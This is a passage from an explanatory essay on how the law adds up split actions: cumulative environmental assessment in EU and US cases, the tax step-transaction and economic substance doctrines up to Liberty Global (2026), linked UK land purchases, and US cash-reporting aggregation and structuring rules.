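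The Commission's complaint about sheep failed. It argued that flocks had grown on 60,000 hectares of hill land in the west and were stripping the soil. The Court accepted that unrestrained growth in sheep farming could harm the environment, but held that the Commission had not shown that grazing as practised in Ireland was a "project". Grazing affected a far larger area than the bulldozers did, but it was not covered because nobody had built anything, which shows that a rule for adding up effects must still define which activities count.

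Ireland lowered its thresholds for forestry and peat in 2001, according to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, but peat cutting continued. The European Commission announced in its *June infringements package* (2026) that it was taking Ireland back to court. It acknowledged that Ireland had changed its law and had since acted against the state-owned peat company and against private sites larger than 50 hectares. But it said that significant cutting on smaller sites still went on without permission or assessment, and that local authorities were not stopping it. Operators without the required permits export 370,000 tonnes of peat a year, worth about €40 million, according to The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court* (2026). So 27 years after the judgment, Ireland was in practice still enforcing the law only above the old 50-hectare limit.

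### Madrid's ring road

In 2008 the same court considered a case of splitting in the ordinary sense. Madrid was rebuilding almost all of its urban ring road, the M-30, and putting long stretches underground. The city divided the scheme into 15 sub-projects. Regional law required an assessment for work on more than five kilometres of existing road, and only one sub-project exceeded that length, although the whole scheme was far longer. By some estimates the scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%.

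In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Directive covers urban roads, although the city argued that it did not mention them. The court also held that expected benefits, which the city had claimed for the environment, are irrelevant to whether a project needs an assessment, and that a developer cannot get round the Directive by splitting a project. The city's claim that it had never meant to avoid the law did not help it. The court left the Spanish court to check whether the 15 parts had to be dealt with together, considering in particular their proximity, similarities and interactions.

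That list does not include independent utility. A rebuilt stretch of ring road is useful even if the next stretch stays as it was, so several of the 15 parts might have passed the American test. Proximity and similarity are also easier for a judge to check than whether someone would have built one part without the other. But their limits are less clear, since two petrol stations on the same street are close together and very similar. The ruling came too late to change much in Madrid. *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*, published by Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport, reported that the road was almost complete.

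Since 1997 the Directive has also listed "cumulation with other projects" among the matters that states must consider in screening, the short check an authority uses to decide whether a project needs a full assessment. A 2014 amendment changed the wording to other "existing and/or approved" projects. Taken literally, the new wording leaves out two applications that arrive in the same week, the situation that *Kleppe* covers. If the two projects are near each other, similar and connected, the Madrid ruling may still require the authority to consider their effects together.

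The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) would introduce quicker assessment procedures, especially for sectors such as renewable energy, electricity grids and data centres. The Commission presented it as leaving the existing directives intact. One article would clarify when a change to a project requires an assessment. The Commission published no formal impact assessment of the proposal, citing urgency.

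Parliament adopted its position in November 2026. According to the Slovak news agency TASR's *EP prijal pozíciu k nariadeniu o urýchlení environmentálnych hodnotení*, members want to limit screening to 45 days and to exempt the maintenance of riverbeds, drainage channels and flood barriers from both screening and assessment. Each such job is small, but one river may need many. Under *Commission v Ireland*, a national government could exempt the whole class only if all the jobs together were unlikely to do significant harm. But that ruling interprets the Directive, and the EU legislature can change what the Directive requires.

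Under another clause in Parliament's version, builders who accidentally harmed a protected species would not count as harming it deliberately so long as its population or conservation status did not deteriorate at national, regional or EU level. Hardly any single building site could worsen a bird species' status across a whole country, so the condition will have an effect only if officials assess the sites together. The text that Parliament's environment committee had approved by 36 votes to 35 did require them to consider combined impact, according to *Snabbare miljöprövning vann med en röst* in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling. Parliament still has to agree a text with the member states, and the European Environmental Bureau expects a provisional deal early in 2027 (*Weber's EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right's help*, 2026).

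### The river today or the river before the first factory

Anyone who adds up effects needs a baseline, the state against which to measure a change. Suppose a clean river can absorb 100 units of waste a day before its fish begin to die, and factories open along it one at a time, each discharging 9 units a day.

| Factory | Waste in the river before it opens | Waste afterwards | Increase compared with the day before | Share of the river's capacity in use |
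|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 9 | 18 | 100% | 18% |
| 6th | 45 | 54 | 20% | 54% |
| 11th | 90 | 99 | 10% | 99% |
| 12th | 99 | 108 | 9% | 108% |

If an official compares each new factory's effect only with the river's current state, each factory will look less harmful than the one before, and the twelfth, which kills the fish, will look the least harmful. An official who compares the total pollution with the clean river will see the danger earlier, and would probably want a full study of the eleventh factory, since it leaves room for only one more unit.

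The same thing happens with any rule that permits changes below a fixed percentage of the current state. If officials approve every project that removes less than 5% of the remaining marsh, and each project removes almost that much, the share left after *n* projects is about 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. About 60% of the marsh is left after ten projects and less than half after fourteen, although every project stayed under the 5% limit.

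Officials still have good reasons to use the present state. They can measure it, whereas records of the river before the first factory may not exist. Refusing the eleventh factory also won't remove the waste of the first ten, so a comparison with the present shows what the decision can change. The Supreme Court said in a footnote in *Kleppe* that if companies later proposed more mines, the agency would study their effect on the environment as it then stood, which would presumably reflect the earlier mines. In 2005 the Council on Environmental Quality likewise told agencies that they could usually account for past actions by describing current conditions.

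An agency that uses a river's current condition as its baseline can overlook the damage earlier projects have done. In *American Rivers v. FERC* (2018), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a new 30-year licence for a series of old hydroelectric dams on the Coosa River in Alabama and Georgia. FERC had used the river with the dams in place as its baseline and found no significant impact. The court set the licence aside, partly because FERC had given so little weight to the damage from decades of damming and the continuing harm from the dams. A similar challenge would be harder to win under the agencies' new procedures and the deference that *Seven County* requires.

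Using only the clean river as a baseline would also be wrong, because a bakery that adds a tenth of a unit to a river carrying 99 would appear to be responsible for 99.1. It makes more sense to use the present river to measure how much the applicant adds, and the clean river to judge whether the total is tolerable. The bakery would then get a quick approval, or a condition to discharge less, and the twelfth factory would be refused.

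Officials must also choose the area against which they measure the effects. Ireland argued that the clearances in the Burren were insignificant because they covered about 250 of the region's 30,000 hectares, or less than 1%. The Court rejected this argument because the clearances were destroying limestone, vegetation and remains of a rare kind. The percentage would have been higher if Ireland had counted only the land that still had all three, though nobody appears to have calculated it.

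### Whether the last applicant pays for everyone

Suppose a full study costs 30. The first ten factories paid nothing because the river had plenty of room. The eleventh must pay all 30 and may still be refused, even though its 9 units do no more harm than any other factory's. If any of the first ten closed, the river would have room again. The rule favors whoever arrived first, so companies that see the limit approaching have a reason to apply before they are ready.

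The objection is strongest when the last applicant is small. Ireland told the Court that assessing a very small area of bog would cost so much, compared with the likely return, that it would end the traditional right of country people to cut turf for their own fires. Screening reduces the burden, because the authority can look at a turf cutter's plot and decide that no further assessment is needed. But it doesn't help an applicant whose project brings the total to a harmful level.

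One reply is that the government should study the region once, before applications come in, and spread the cost. If a study of the whole river costs 44 and eleven factories share it, each pays 4. Each application can then rely on the regional study and cover only what is particular to its own site. Since 2001 the EU has required governments to assess many of their own plans and programmes in this way, under a separate directive. The difficulty, which Justice Powell identified, is that somebody has to forecast how many factories will come. If only three do, either they pay nearly 15 each or the public covers the shortfall. Using scenarios of low, medium and high development, as the Great Plains study did, makes the forecast less risky. A regional study also needs a body willing to write it, and after *Kleppe* American agencies could avoid having to write one by not proposing a regional plan.

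A regional study describes the problem but doesn't settle who bears the burden of fixing it. A government can settle that by setting a shared limit and dividing it. With a limit of 100 and twelve factories, each may discharge 8.33 units, so the first eleven cut their current discharge by about 7% and the twelfth can open. Alternatively, the twelfth can pay one of the others to cut back. Under the Clean Water Act, US states do something similar for polluted rivers, calculating how much of a pollutant a river can take each day and dividing that amount among the sources.

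The older factories will object that they already have permits and have built their plants around them, and a government that wants to avoid a fight or a claim for compensation may put the cost on newcomers after all. Shared limits also work best with a few large sources that inspectors can measure. The Clean Water Act gives federal officials no direct way to make individual farms keep to their share of the runoff, and Ireland's experience with peat suggests that a limit has little effect when nobody inspects the small sites.

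When there are many small users, it may be easier to change their financial incentives. State aid had encouraged both the forestry and the sheep farming in the Irish case. Ireland told the Court that it planned, from 1998, to pay sheep premiums in degraded areas only to farmers who had joined a scheme that restricted intensive farming. Under this plan, no farmer would have needed an environmental study, and nobody would have had to decide which flock made the combined effect too large.

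## Tax: when several steps are treated as one transaction

Tax officials often have to add up steps because the tax on a sum of money depends on how it reached its owner. In the United States, a shareholder who receives a dividend generally owes tax on all of it. A shareholder who sells shares owes tax only on the gain, which is the price less what the shares cost, and often at a lower rate. Two shareholders can therefore receive the same cash and owe very different amounts, so anyone planning a sale has good reason to think about the order of the steps.

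In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given them to her, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. But the Revenue Act of 1928 let shareholders receive shares free of immediate tax in a corporate reorganisation, which it defined to include a company's transfer of assets to a second company that the first company's shareholders controlled immediately afterwards.

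She therefore took a longer route. On 18 September she had a new company, Averill, set up. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to her. On 24 September Averill dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares, its only assets. She sold them at once for $133,333 and reported a capital gain of $76,008, after subtracting part of the cost of her United Mortgage shares.

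According to the appeals court in *Helvering v. Gregory*, the Commissioner of Internal Revenue disregarded every step that involved Averill and taxed Gregory as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend in Monitor shares. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible. But he thought that a sentence in a statute may mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes.

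The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), agreed with him. It set aside her wish to avoid tax and considered whether she had done what Congress intended. Congress meant the reorganising of a business, and Averill had never done any business or been meant to. The justices called the plan "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization". Lawyers still disagree about whether the Court only interpreted the word "reorganization" or gave judges a general power to disregard steps that do nothing except save tax.

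The Supreme Court gave the step-transaction doctrine its standard wording in *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Clark* (1989). Under the doctrine, judges may not consider "interrelated yet formally distinct steps in an integrated transaction" apart from the transaction as a whole. They can link "all interdependent steps with legal or business significance" and base the tax on a realistic view of what happened.

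In that case the doctrine helped the taxpayer. Donald Clark owned a company that NL Industries wanted to acquire by merger. NL offered him either 425,000 of its own shares or 300,000 shares and $3.25 million in cash, and he chose the shares and cash. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sought to tax the cash as if his own company had paid him a dividend just before the merger. The Court refused to separate the cash from the merger. It treated him as if he had taken all 425,000 shares and then sold 125,000 of them back to NL, which made the cash a capital gain.

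### Three tests on one set of facts

Judges have never agreed on a single test for when to treat several steps as one transaction. They use three, and sometimes apply all of them in one judgment. An invented example shows how the tests differ.

A family owns a brewing company. In January a larger brewer acquires it in exchange for newly issued shares, under a contract that also requires the buyer to merge the company into itself in March, which it does. In June the family sells half of its new shares for cash. It had no duty to sell, but it has a large loan to repay in July and would not have accepted shares it could not sell by then. In November it sells the other half. It had told its adviser in January that it intended to, but it would have gone ahead with the deal even if it had had to keep those shares. Suppose the family can defer tax on the exchange only if it keeps at least 40% of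 the new shares.

| Test | When a court joins the steps | Steps joined | Share of the new shares that the family kept | Tax on the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | The parties were legally bound to take the later step when they took the earlier one | January and March | 100% | Postponed |
| Interdependence | The earlier steps would have been pointless without the later one | January, March and June | 50% | Postponed |
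| End result | The parties intended all the steps from the outset, in order to reach a particular result | All four | 0% | Due at once |

The binding commitment test comes from *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone and Telegraph moved its business in three north-western states into a new company. In 1961 it gave its shareholders rights to buy about 57% of the new company, and in 1963 it offered them the rest. The shareholders would have escaped immediate tax if Pacific had distributed control of the new company, defined as 80%, so they wanted the Supreme Court to add the two distributions together. The Court declined because Pacific had not bound itself in 1961 to distribute the remainder. Tax is calculated year by year, and the Court did not want the tax on one year's events to depend indefinitely on what might happen later.

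The binding-commitment test is easy for a judge to apply, but the parties can avoid it almost as easily by leaving the last step out of the contract and trusting each other to take it. In *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969), the Court of Claims observed that the doctrine would be a dead letter if it applied only when the parties were bound. Tenco's shareholders had sold their shares to Minute Maid, the juice company, for cash, notes and Minute Maid shares. A few months later Minute Maid merged Tenco into itself, although it had no duty to. The judges treated the sale and the merger as one transaction because the parties had aimed at a merger from the beginning. Here too, the taxpayer had asked for the steps to be combined. King Enterprises was one of the sellers, and its cash would then count as a dividend, most of which a company could deduct.

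Two cases show how much the end-result test depends on what the parties intended. In both, owners of McDonald's franchises exchanged their companies for McDonald's shares in the 1970s and sold nearly all the shares within nine months. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the IRS argued that the exchange and the later sale were a single sale for cash, taxable immediately. The Tax Court found that the Penrods had meant to keep the shares when they received them and changed their minds later, so it treated the steps separately. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), the sellers had insisted from the start on shares that they could sell. McDonald's wanted the steps joined because a taxable purchase would give it larger deductions for wear on the restaurants. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with McDonald's under both the end-result and interdependence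 tests.

The two decisions are consistent, but a judge who saw only the dates and amounts could not have told the cases apart. In 1998 the Treasury largely ended such disputes with a regulation under which a seller's later sale of the shares to unrelated buyers no longer matters. Under it, the brewing family could sell all its shares on the stock exchange and still postpone the tax.

The interdependence test relies less on people's memories of what they intended. In *Redding v. Commissioner* (1980), the Indianapolis Water Company gave its shareholders warrants to buy shares of a subsidiary at a set price. The shareholders argued that receiving the warrants and using them were a single tax-free distribution of the subsidiary's shares. The Seventh Circuit disagreed because holders could sell the warrants on the market for a short period, so the warrants had value even to a shareholder who never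 bought the subsidiary's shares. The first step was therefore not pointless without the second, and the warrants were taxable when the shareholders received them. The reasoning resembles the independent utility test for roads, and it raises the same difficulty when a step has some value alone but much more in combination.

### The same sale by two different sellers

The hardest cases are those where the parties could have reached almost the same result by either of two ordinary routes. In the 1940s, if a company sold a building at a profit and passed the money to its owners, both the company and the owners owed tax. If it instead closed down and gave the building to its owners, who then sold it, only the owners owed tax.

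In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), a couple owned a company whose only asset was an apartment building in Miami Beach. The company agreed orally to sell the building to its tenants. When the parties met to write the contract, the company's lawyer said the company could not go ahead because the tax would be too high. The next day the company voted to hand the building to the couple, who sold it three days later on essentially the same terms. The $1,000 the buyer had already paid the company counted towards the price. The Supreme Court treated the company as the seller and the couple as merely passing on the title.

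In *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.* (1950), a small Kentucky electricity company was losing business to a local cooperative that could buy cheap power from the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its shareholders offered the cooperative their shares. The cooperative wanted only the equipment, but the company refused to sell it because it would owe tax on the sale. The shareholders then offered to close the company, take the equipment and sell it to the cooperative themselves, which they did. The Supreme Court held that the shareholders were the sellers, so the company owed no tax on the sale.

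In both cases the buyer ended up with the property and the shareholders with the cash, and the property passed through the shareholders to avoid the company's tax. Justice Hugo Black, who wrote both opinions, distinguished the cases because in Miami Beach the company had negotiated the sale itself, while in Kentucky the shareholders had negotiated for themselves throughout. He conceded that the distinction could be shadowy and artificial in a company with few owners, but said Congress had chosen to make it.

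One objection to the rule is that it rewards early legal advice. The Miami Beach couple lost because their lawyer spoke up on the day of signing and not a few months earlier. But joining the steps in every such case would also be wrong, because it would tax companies on sales they never made. Courts have to respect both sales by companies and sales by shareholders, so they need some fact to tell them apart, and evidence of who negotiated the deal is at least hard to fake afterwards.

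Congress eventually changed the tax rules so that judges seldom need to know who negotiated the sale. From 1954, a company that was closing down could usually sell its assets within twelve months without paying tax on the gain, so it no longer needed to pass them to its owners first. Since 1986, a company has owed tax on the gain whether it sells an asset or gives it to its owners when it closes.

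### Joining steps and inventing them

When a court joins steps, the result can fall into a legal category that the parties never used. In 1991 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states, considered a grocery wholesaler that had sold a subsidiary through a merger, immediately bought back most of its assets and claimed a loss on the sale. The judges treated the sale and repurchase as one transaction and concluded that the wholesaler had in substance closed the subsidiary and kept its assets, for which the law allowed no loss. Tax Notes published the decision under the heading *Tenth Circuit Applies Step Transaction Doctrine to Liquidation of Subsidiary* (1991).

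The IRS went further in *Esmark v. Commissioner* (1988) and lost. Mobil, an oil company, wanted an energy business owned by the conglomerate Esmark. Mobil bought about half of Esmark's shares from the public, then gave them to Esmark in exchange for the business. Under the law at the time, Esmark owed no tax when it gave a subsidiary to a large shareholder in exchange for its own shares. The IRS wanted to tax Esmark as if it had sold the business to Mobil for cash and used the cash to buy its own shares from the public.

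Esmark had done neither of those things. The Tax Court found that the IRS was inventing new steps rather than combining existing ones. There are usually several routes to the same result, and each may be taxed differently. Without this limit, officials could always replace the route the parties took with the one that carried the highest tax. Mrs Gregory's case differs because, once a court leaves out Averill, it is left with something that really happened, the transfer of United Mortgage's Monitor shares to its owner.

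Taxpayers may therefore choose the cheaper of two real ways to structure a deal, even when the results are nearly the same. The Tax Adviser, a journal for tax accountants, compares two IRS rulings from 2001 and 2008 in which a parent company acquired a target through a subsidiary and then absorbed the target's assets. The IRS treated the steps as one reorganisation when the parent absorbed the assets by merger, but as a purchase of shares followed by a separate liquidation when the parent did so by liquidating the target. The journal recommends choosing the form carefully even when the IRS is expected to apply the step-transaction doctrine.

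### How settled a plan must be in Britain

British judges were slower to join steps. In the 1930s the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, required judges to respect the legal form of any genuine transaction, whatever its purpose. That changed with *W. T. Ramsay v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981). A farming company with a taxable gain of about £188,000 bought a ready-made scheme to cancel it. The company made two equal loans to a company it had just acquired, then used an option to raise the interest on one and cut it on the other. It sold the loan that had gained value and claimed the profit was tax-free. It also claimed the matching loss, on its shares in the borrower, against its taxable gain. Apart from the fees, the scheme left its finances almost unchanged.

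Lord Wilberforce accepted that every document was genuine, but held that a court need not examine each one separately from the plan it belonged to. Taken as a whole, the scheme produced neither a gain nor a loss. Three years later, in *Furniss v Dawson*, the Lords applied the idea to a plan with a lasting result. A family had exchanged its shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which then sold the family's original shares to the real buyer. The judges disregarded the intermediate company and taxed the family as if it had sold directly.

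In *Craven v White* (1988), the House of Lords had to decide how settled a plan must be. The White family moved the shares of its company to an Isle of Man company, which sold them within weeks. But on the day of the transfer the family was still negotiating a merger with one party and a sale to another, and either deal might have failed. By three votes to two, the Lords refused to treat the steps as one transaction. Lord Oliver wrote that when the parties take the first step, there must be no practical likelihood that the later ones will not follow. His test is looser than the American binding commitment test, since it requires no contract, and stricter than the end-result test, since intention alone is not enough.

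The Lords also decided an appeal involving a numerical threshold at the same time. A tax on development land, since abolished, exempted the first £50,000 that each owner gained in a year. While negotiating the sale of a site, Bowater Property Developments transferred it in fifths to five companies in its group so that each could use the exemption. The buyer withdrew, but returned and bought the land the following year. Nobody doubted the reason for the split, but it succeeded because the sale was far from certain when Bowater made the transfers.

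Planners could exploit that reasoning by adding some uncertainty. In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution* (2004), the parties to a scheme deliberately left a small chance that it would not go as planned. The Lords disregarded that chance, which had no commercial reason, and considered the scheme as the parties meant it to work. Judges in this line of cases now say their task is to work out what Parliament intended a tax to cover and then examine the facts realistically. The same series of steps may count as one transaction under one statute and several under another.

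### Linked purchases of land

Parliament wrote its own aggregation rule for land purchases. Buyers in England and Northern Ireland pay stamp duty land tax in bands. Since March 2016 the rate on commercial property has been 0% on the first £150,000 of the price, 2% on the next £100,000 and 5% on the rest. A buyer who pays £150,000 for a shop owes nothing, and neither does someone who buys two shops at that price in separate, unconnected deals.

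Under the Finance Act 2003, purchases are linked if they form part of a single scheme, arrangement or series of transactions between the same buyer and seller, or people connected with them. The buyer must then calculate the tax on the total price. For the two shops the total is £300,000, so the tax is 2% of £100,000 plus 5% of £50,000, or £4,500. The buyer divides this between the purchases in proportion to their prices, so each bears £2,250.

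The tax on any total *P* above £250,000 is 5% of *P* less £10,500. The £10,500 is the value of the two lower-rate bands, which each separate purchase gets in full. A buyer who could divide a £1 million estate into four unlinked purchases of £250,000 would therefore save three times £10,500, and pay £8,000 instead of £39,500. The incentive to split near a threshold was often greater before March 2016, because a single rate applied to the whole price. The tax on the two linked shops would then have been 3% of £300,000, or £9,000. The change to bands halved the tax in this example but did not remove the incentive to split.

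The Act sets no time limit, so a purchase next year can be linked to one this year, and the buyer must then file a further return for the earlier purchase and pay the difference. A buyer therefore can't avoid the link just by waiting, though a longer gap makes it harder for the tax authority to show that the purchases belong to one arrangement. Repeated business between the same parties isn't enough to link purchases. In *Attorney-General v Cohen* (1937), decided under an older stamp duty with similar wording, a man had bought several houses as separate lots at one auction. The Court of Appeal did not add them up, because each lot was its own bargain.

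The condition about the seller leaves the largest gap. Someone who buys a whole street, one shop from each of ten unrelated owners, may have a single plan, but the purchases are not linked. This makes sense for a tax on deals, because nobody has split one. It would work poorly for an official concerned with how much of the street one person owned.

### *Liberty Global*: four steps in four days

American judges have recently disagreed about how much of a plan to consider at once. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the Tenth Circuit applied the economic substance doctrine, which, like the step-transaction doctrine, descends from Mrs Gregory's case. A court using the step-transaction doctrine combines steps and taxes the combination, while a court using the economic substance doctrine refuses a tax benefit that comes from a transaction with no real effect or purpose beyond tax.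 The government argued both doctrines, but the trial court ruled only on economic substance.

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction now has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. Judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if the 2010 provision had never existed. The provision defines a transaction to include a series of transactions.

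Liberty Global, Inc., a Denver-based telecommunications company with a British parent, found a gap in the 2017 tax reform. The reform taxes American companies every year on most of the profits of the foreign companies they control, but only if they still own them on the last day of the foreign companies' tax year. It also lets them deduct dividends from foreign companies. When an American group sells a foreign company, the law treats the gain as a dividend, up to the amount of that company's earnings. So if a group sold a foreign company with large earnings to a foreign buyer before the year ended, nobody paid the annual tax on those earnings, but the group could still use them to turn its gain into a deductible dividend.

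Liberty owned 56.6% of Telenet Group Holding, a Belgian company, through a British subsidiary. It wanted to sell that stake to its own British parent and needed Telenet to have earnings. Liberty and its advisers planned a series of steps, code-named Project Soy, that went through sixteen versions. The companies carried out the final version in four days in December 2018.

| Step | What the companies did | Result for American tax |
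|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telenet's operating company reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion | The operating company owed its parent, Telenet Group Holding, a corresponding sum |
| 2 | Telenet Group Holding bought a finance company from the operating company for $4 | The operating company's debts to the finance company now counted as debts to Telenet Group Holding |
| 3 | The operating company replaced some of its ordinary shares with debt and preferred shares, and changed its legal form | Telenet Group Holding had, on paper, exchanged its whole business for new shares and debt, at a gain of $4.6 billion |
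| 4 | Liberty's subsidiary sold its stake in Telenet Group Holding to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note | Liberty had a gain of $2.4 billion, which it claimed to be a fully deductible dividend |

The trial court put the earnings from the first three steps at $4.8 billion. Liberty's 56.6% share would be about $2.7 billion, enough to cover the whole gain.

Liberty knew that the Treasury was planning a regulation to close the gap and that it might apply retroactively. The Treasury issued the regulation in 2019, and Liberty at first complied, reporting almost $2 billion of the earnings as taxable and deducting about $360 million. Two months later it filed an amended return that deducted the full $2.4 billion, and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial judge, R. Brooke Jackson, agreed that the regulation was invalid because the Treasury had issued it without first inviting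 public comment. But he refused the refund under the economic substance doctrine.

By the time of the appeal, Liberty had conceded that each of the first three steps left its economic position essentially unchanged and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It had also conceded that it probably would not have taken them without the sale in step four. Its remaining argument was that the doctrine was irrelevant, because every step complied with the code and some, such as choosing a company's legal form, were ordinary business decisions. A 2010 congressional committee report had listed similar decisions as ones the doctrine was not meant to disturb.

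On 21 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. Judge Michael Murphy, writing for the majority, defined the transaction as the whole of Project Soy, relying on the short period, the close connection between the steps and Liberty's own admissions. He found that the project as a whole was plainly not an ordinary business decision, even if some of its parts might have been. If one ordinary step were enough to exclude the doctrine, he added, tax advisers would put one into every scheme. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) advises companies that may face similar challenges to define the scope of a transaction carefully.

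The court considered all four steps together to decide whether the doctrine applied, but it upheld a ruling that disregarded only the first three, which left the fourth, the sale, standing with $2.4 billion of taxable gain. The judges did not address Liberty's argument that the doctrine must apply to every step or to none, because the company had not raised it in the trial court. Treating the sale differently at the two stages can be defended, since the first three steps had no substance and the sale did, but it gives a court considerable freedom to reach the result it prefers.

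Judge Allison Eid dissented. In her view, Congress had made relevance a separate condition, and the doctrine is relevant only when the tax rule depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. Words such as "reorganization", "indebtedness" and "loss" depend on economic reality, which is how she explained *Gregory*, but a rule that lets a company choose its legal form or the date it sells shares does not. She therefore examined Project Soy one step at a time. Because the government accepted that Liberty had really made a gain on the sale, she saw only a choice about timing, and in *Cottage Savings Association v. Commissioner* (1991) the Supreme Court had allowed taxpayers to choose when to realise a loss. She also pointed out that the government would have taxed the earnings as real if Liberty had sold on 31 December, so it could hardly call them artificial because the sale took place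 three days earlier.

That last argument is a good one, but Liberty had already admitted that the steps that created the earnings had no substance. The majority seems to have the better case on the choice of unit. Mrs Gregory's plan would also look harmless if a judge examined only one step at a time, since people may form companies, transfer shares and close companies down. Eid would reply that the word "reorganization" required the judges in 1935 to consider the whole plan, and that nothing in the rules Liberty used does the same. Her objection to the majority's wider test is harder to answer. That test makes the doctrine relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend, and Congress often leaves little evidence of what it intended. Here the evidence was unusually clear, and Liberty did not argue that Congress had wanted this result.

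The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), in which the Tax Court unanimously held that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question from whether the two conditions in the 2010 provision are met. To decide relevance, the court examined how earlier judges had treated the kind of deduction at issue, which was for payments the taxpayers had made to insurance companies they owned. It found the doctrine relevant and applied it, and the taxpayers lost. The two courts disagree about the method, and it is not obvious that Liberty would have won in the Tax Court.

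The size of the conflict is disputed. Miller & Chevalier, whose lawyers had filed a brief supporting Liberty, points out in *Liberty Global Decision Sheds Minimal Light* that the majority never adopted Judge Jackson's view that relevance is not a separate question. The majority only called the issue a red herring in this case. But an industry group that wanted the full court to rehear the case counted four competing standards, those of Judge Jackson, the majority, the dissent and the Tax Court, according to Mondaq's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026).

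On 17 August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case. Three of its twelve active judges voted to rehear it, and Eid cited *Patel* in a short dissent in support of her view. In November the company announced that it would ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026).

Law firms differ on whether Liberty Global was penalised. The Tenth Circuit's opinion mentions no penalty and only affirms the refusal of a refund, but National Law Review's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026) reports that the court imposed a penalty of 40%. The confusion may come from the general rule that a taxpayer who loses on economic substance owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if it did not disclose the transaction. The taxpayer owes this penalty even if it acted reasonably, as Mondaq's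 *Threshold Relevancy Determination Rejected* (2026) explains. The government is seeking penalties from Liberty in a separate collection case, and McDermott Will & Schulte put that claim at about $284 million in tax and penalties for 2018.

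## Cash reporting: when splitting a deposit is itself a crime

When a court joins the steps of a tax scheme, the taxpayer owes tax on the whole and perhaps a penalty, but someone who splits a cash deposit to avoid a bank report can go to prison, even if the money was legally obtained and the report would have cost nothing. American law addresses this splitting in two ways. Banks must add up the cash transactions a customer makes in one business day, whatever the customer's reasons. The offence of structuring covers anyone who splits transactions to evade the report, even over several weeks.

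Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act because criminals were increasingly moving money through banks. Reports on cash above $10,000 go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, and tax and criminal investigators can consult them. A report doesn't imply wrongdoing, and a dealer who sells a used car for $12,000 in cash and deposits it will trigger one. The bank fills in the form, which takes the customer only a few minutes. Unlike a developer who splits a housing project to save fees and avoid delay, people who split deposits mostly want to keep the government from noticing the money.

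### Adding up one day's cash

*Aggregation*, a rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and bring in, or take out, more than $10,000 in one business day. The examples below assume the bank knows who is behind each transaction.

| Cash transactions | Report? | Reason |
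|---|---|---|
| $6,000 paid in at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon | Yes | All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank |
| $6,000 paid in by a shop owner and $5,000 by her assistant, for the shop | Yes | Both deposits are for the same person |
| $6,000 paid in on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday | Yes | Weekend deposits count as the next business day's |
| $6,000 paid in and $5,000 taken out on the same day | No | Cash in and cash out have separate totals |
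| $6,000 paid in on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday | No | Each business day has its own total |
| $6,000 paid in at one bank and $5,000 at another | No | Each bank counts only its own transactions |

The condition about knowledge matters because tellers in different branches may each see only part of the day's business. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank argued that the law had never clearly required it to report a customer who took out more than $10,000 by cashing several smaller cheques at once. The customer, James McDonough, had done this on 31 visits to the same branch. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled against the bank. It held that a company can break the law wilfully through the combined knowledge of its employees, or through flagrant indifference to its duties, according to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England,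 N.A.* The rule for casinos goes further and deems a casino to know whatever its employees learn in the course of their work, including from its own books and logs, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *Aggregation*.

The same-day rule applies whatever the customer's motive. If two deposits in one day together exceed the threshold, the bank must file a report whether the customer is honest or a drug dealer, and making the deposits is not in itself wrong. But the rule is easy to avoid. A person with $45,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on each of five days, or at each of five banks in one afternoon, and no bank will have to file a report.

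### Splitting across several days before 1986

In November 1980 Theodore Anzalone began buying cashier's cheques, which are drawn on a bank's own funds, from a bank in Boston. On the 13th he bought three for $8,500 each, two from different tellers at one branch and the third at another branch. Between 18 November and 1 December he bought nine more, totalling $75,000. None of the cheques was for more than $10,000. They were used to pay a stockbroker for bonds bought for the wife and mother of a public official. The bank filed no report. Prosecutors charged Anzalone, but not the bank, with concealing a material fact from the government and causing the bank to fail in its duty to report.

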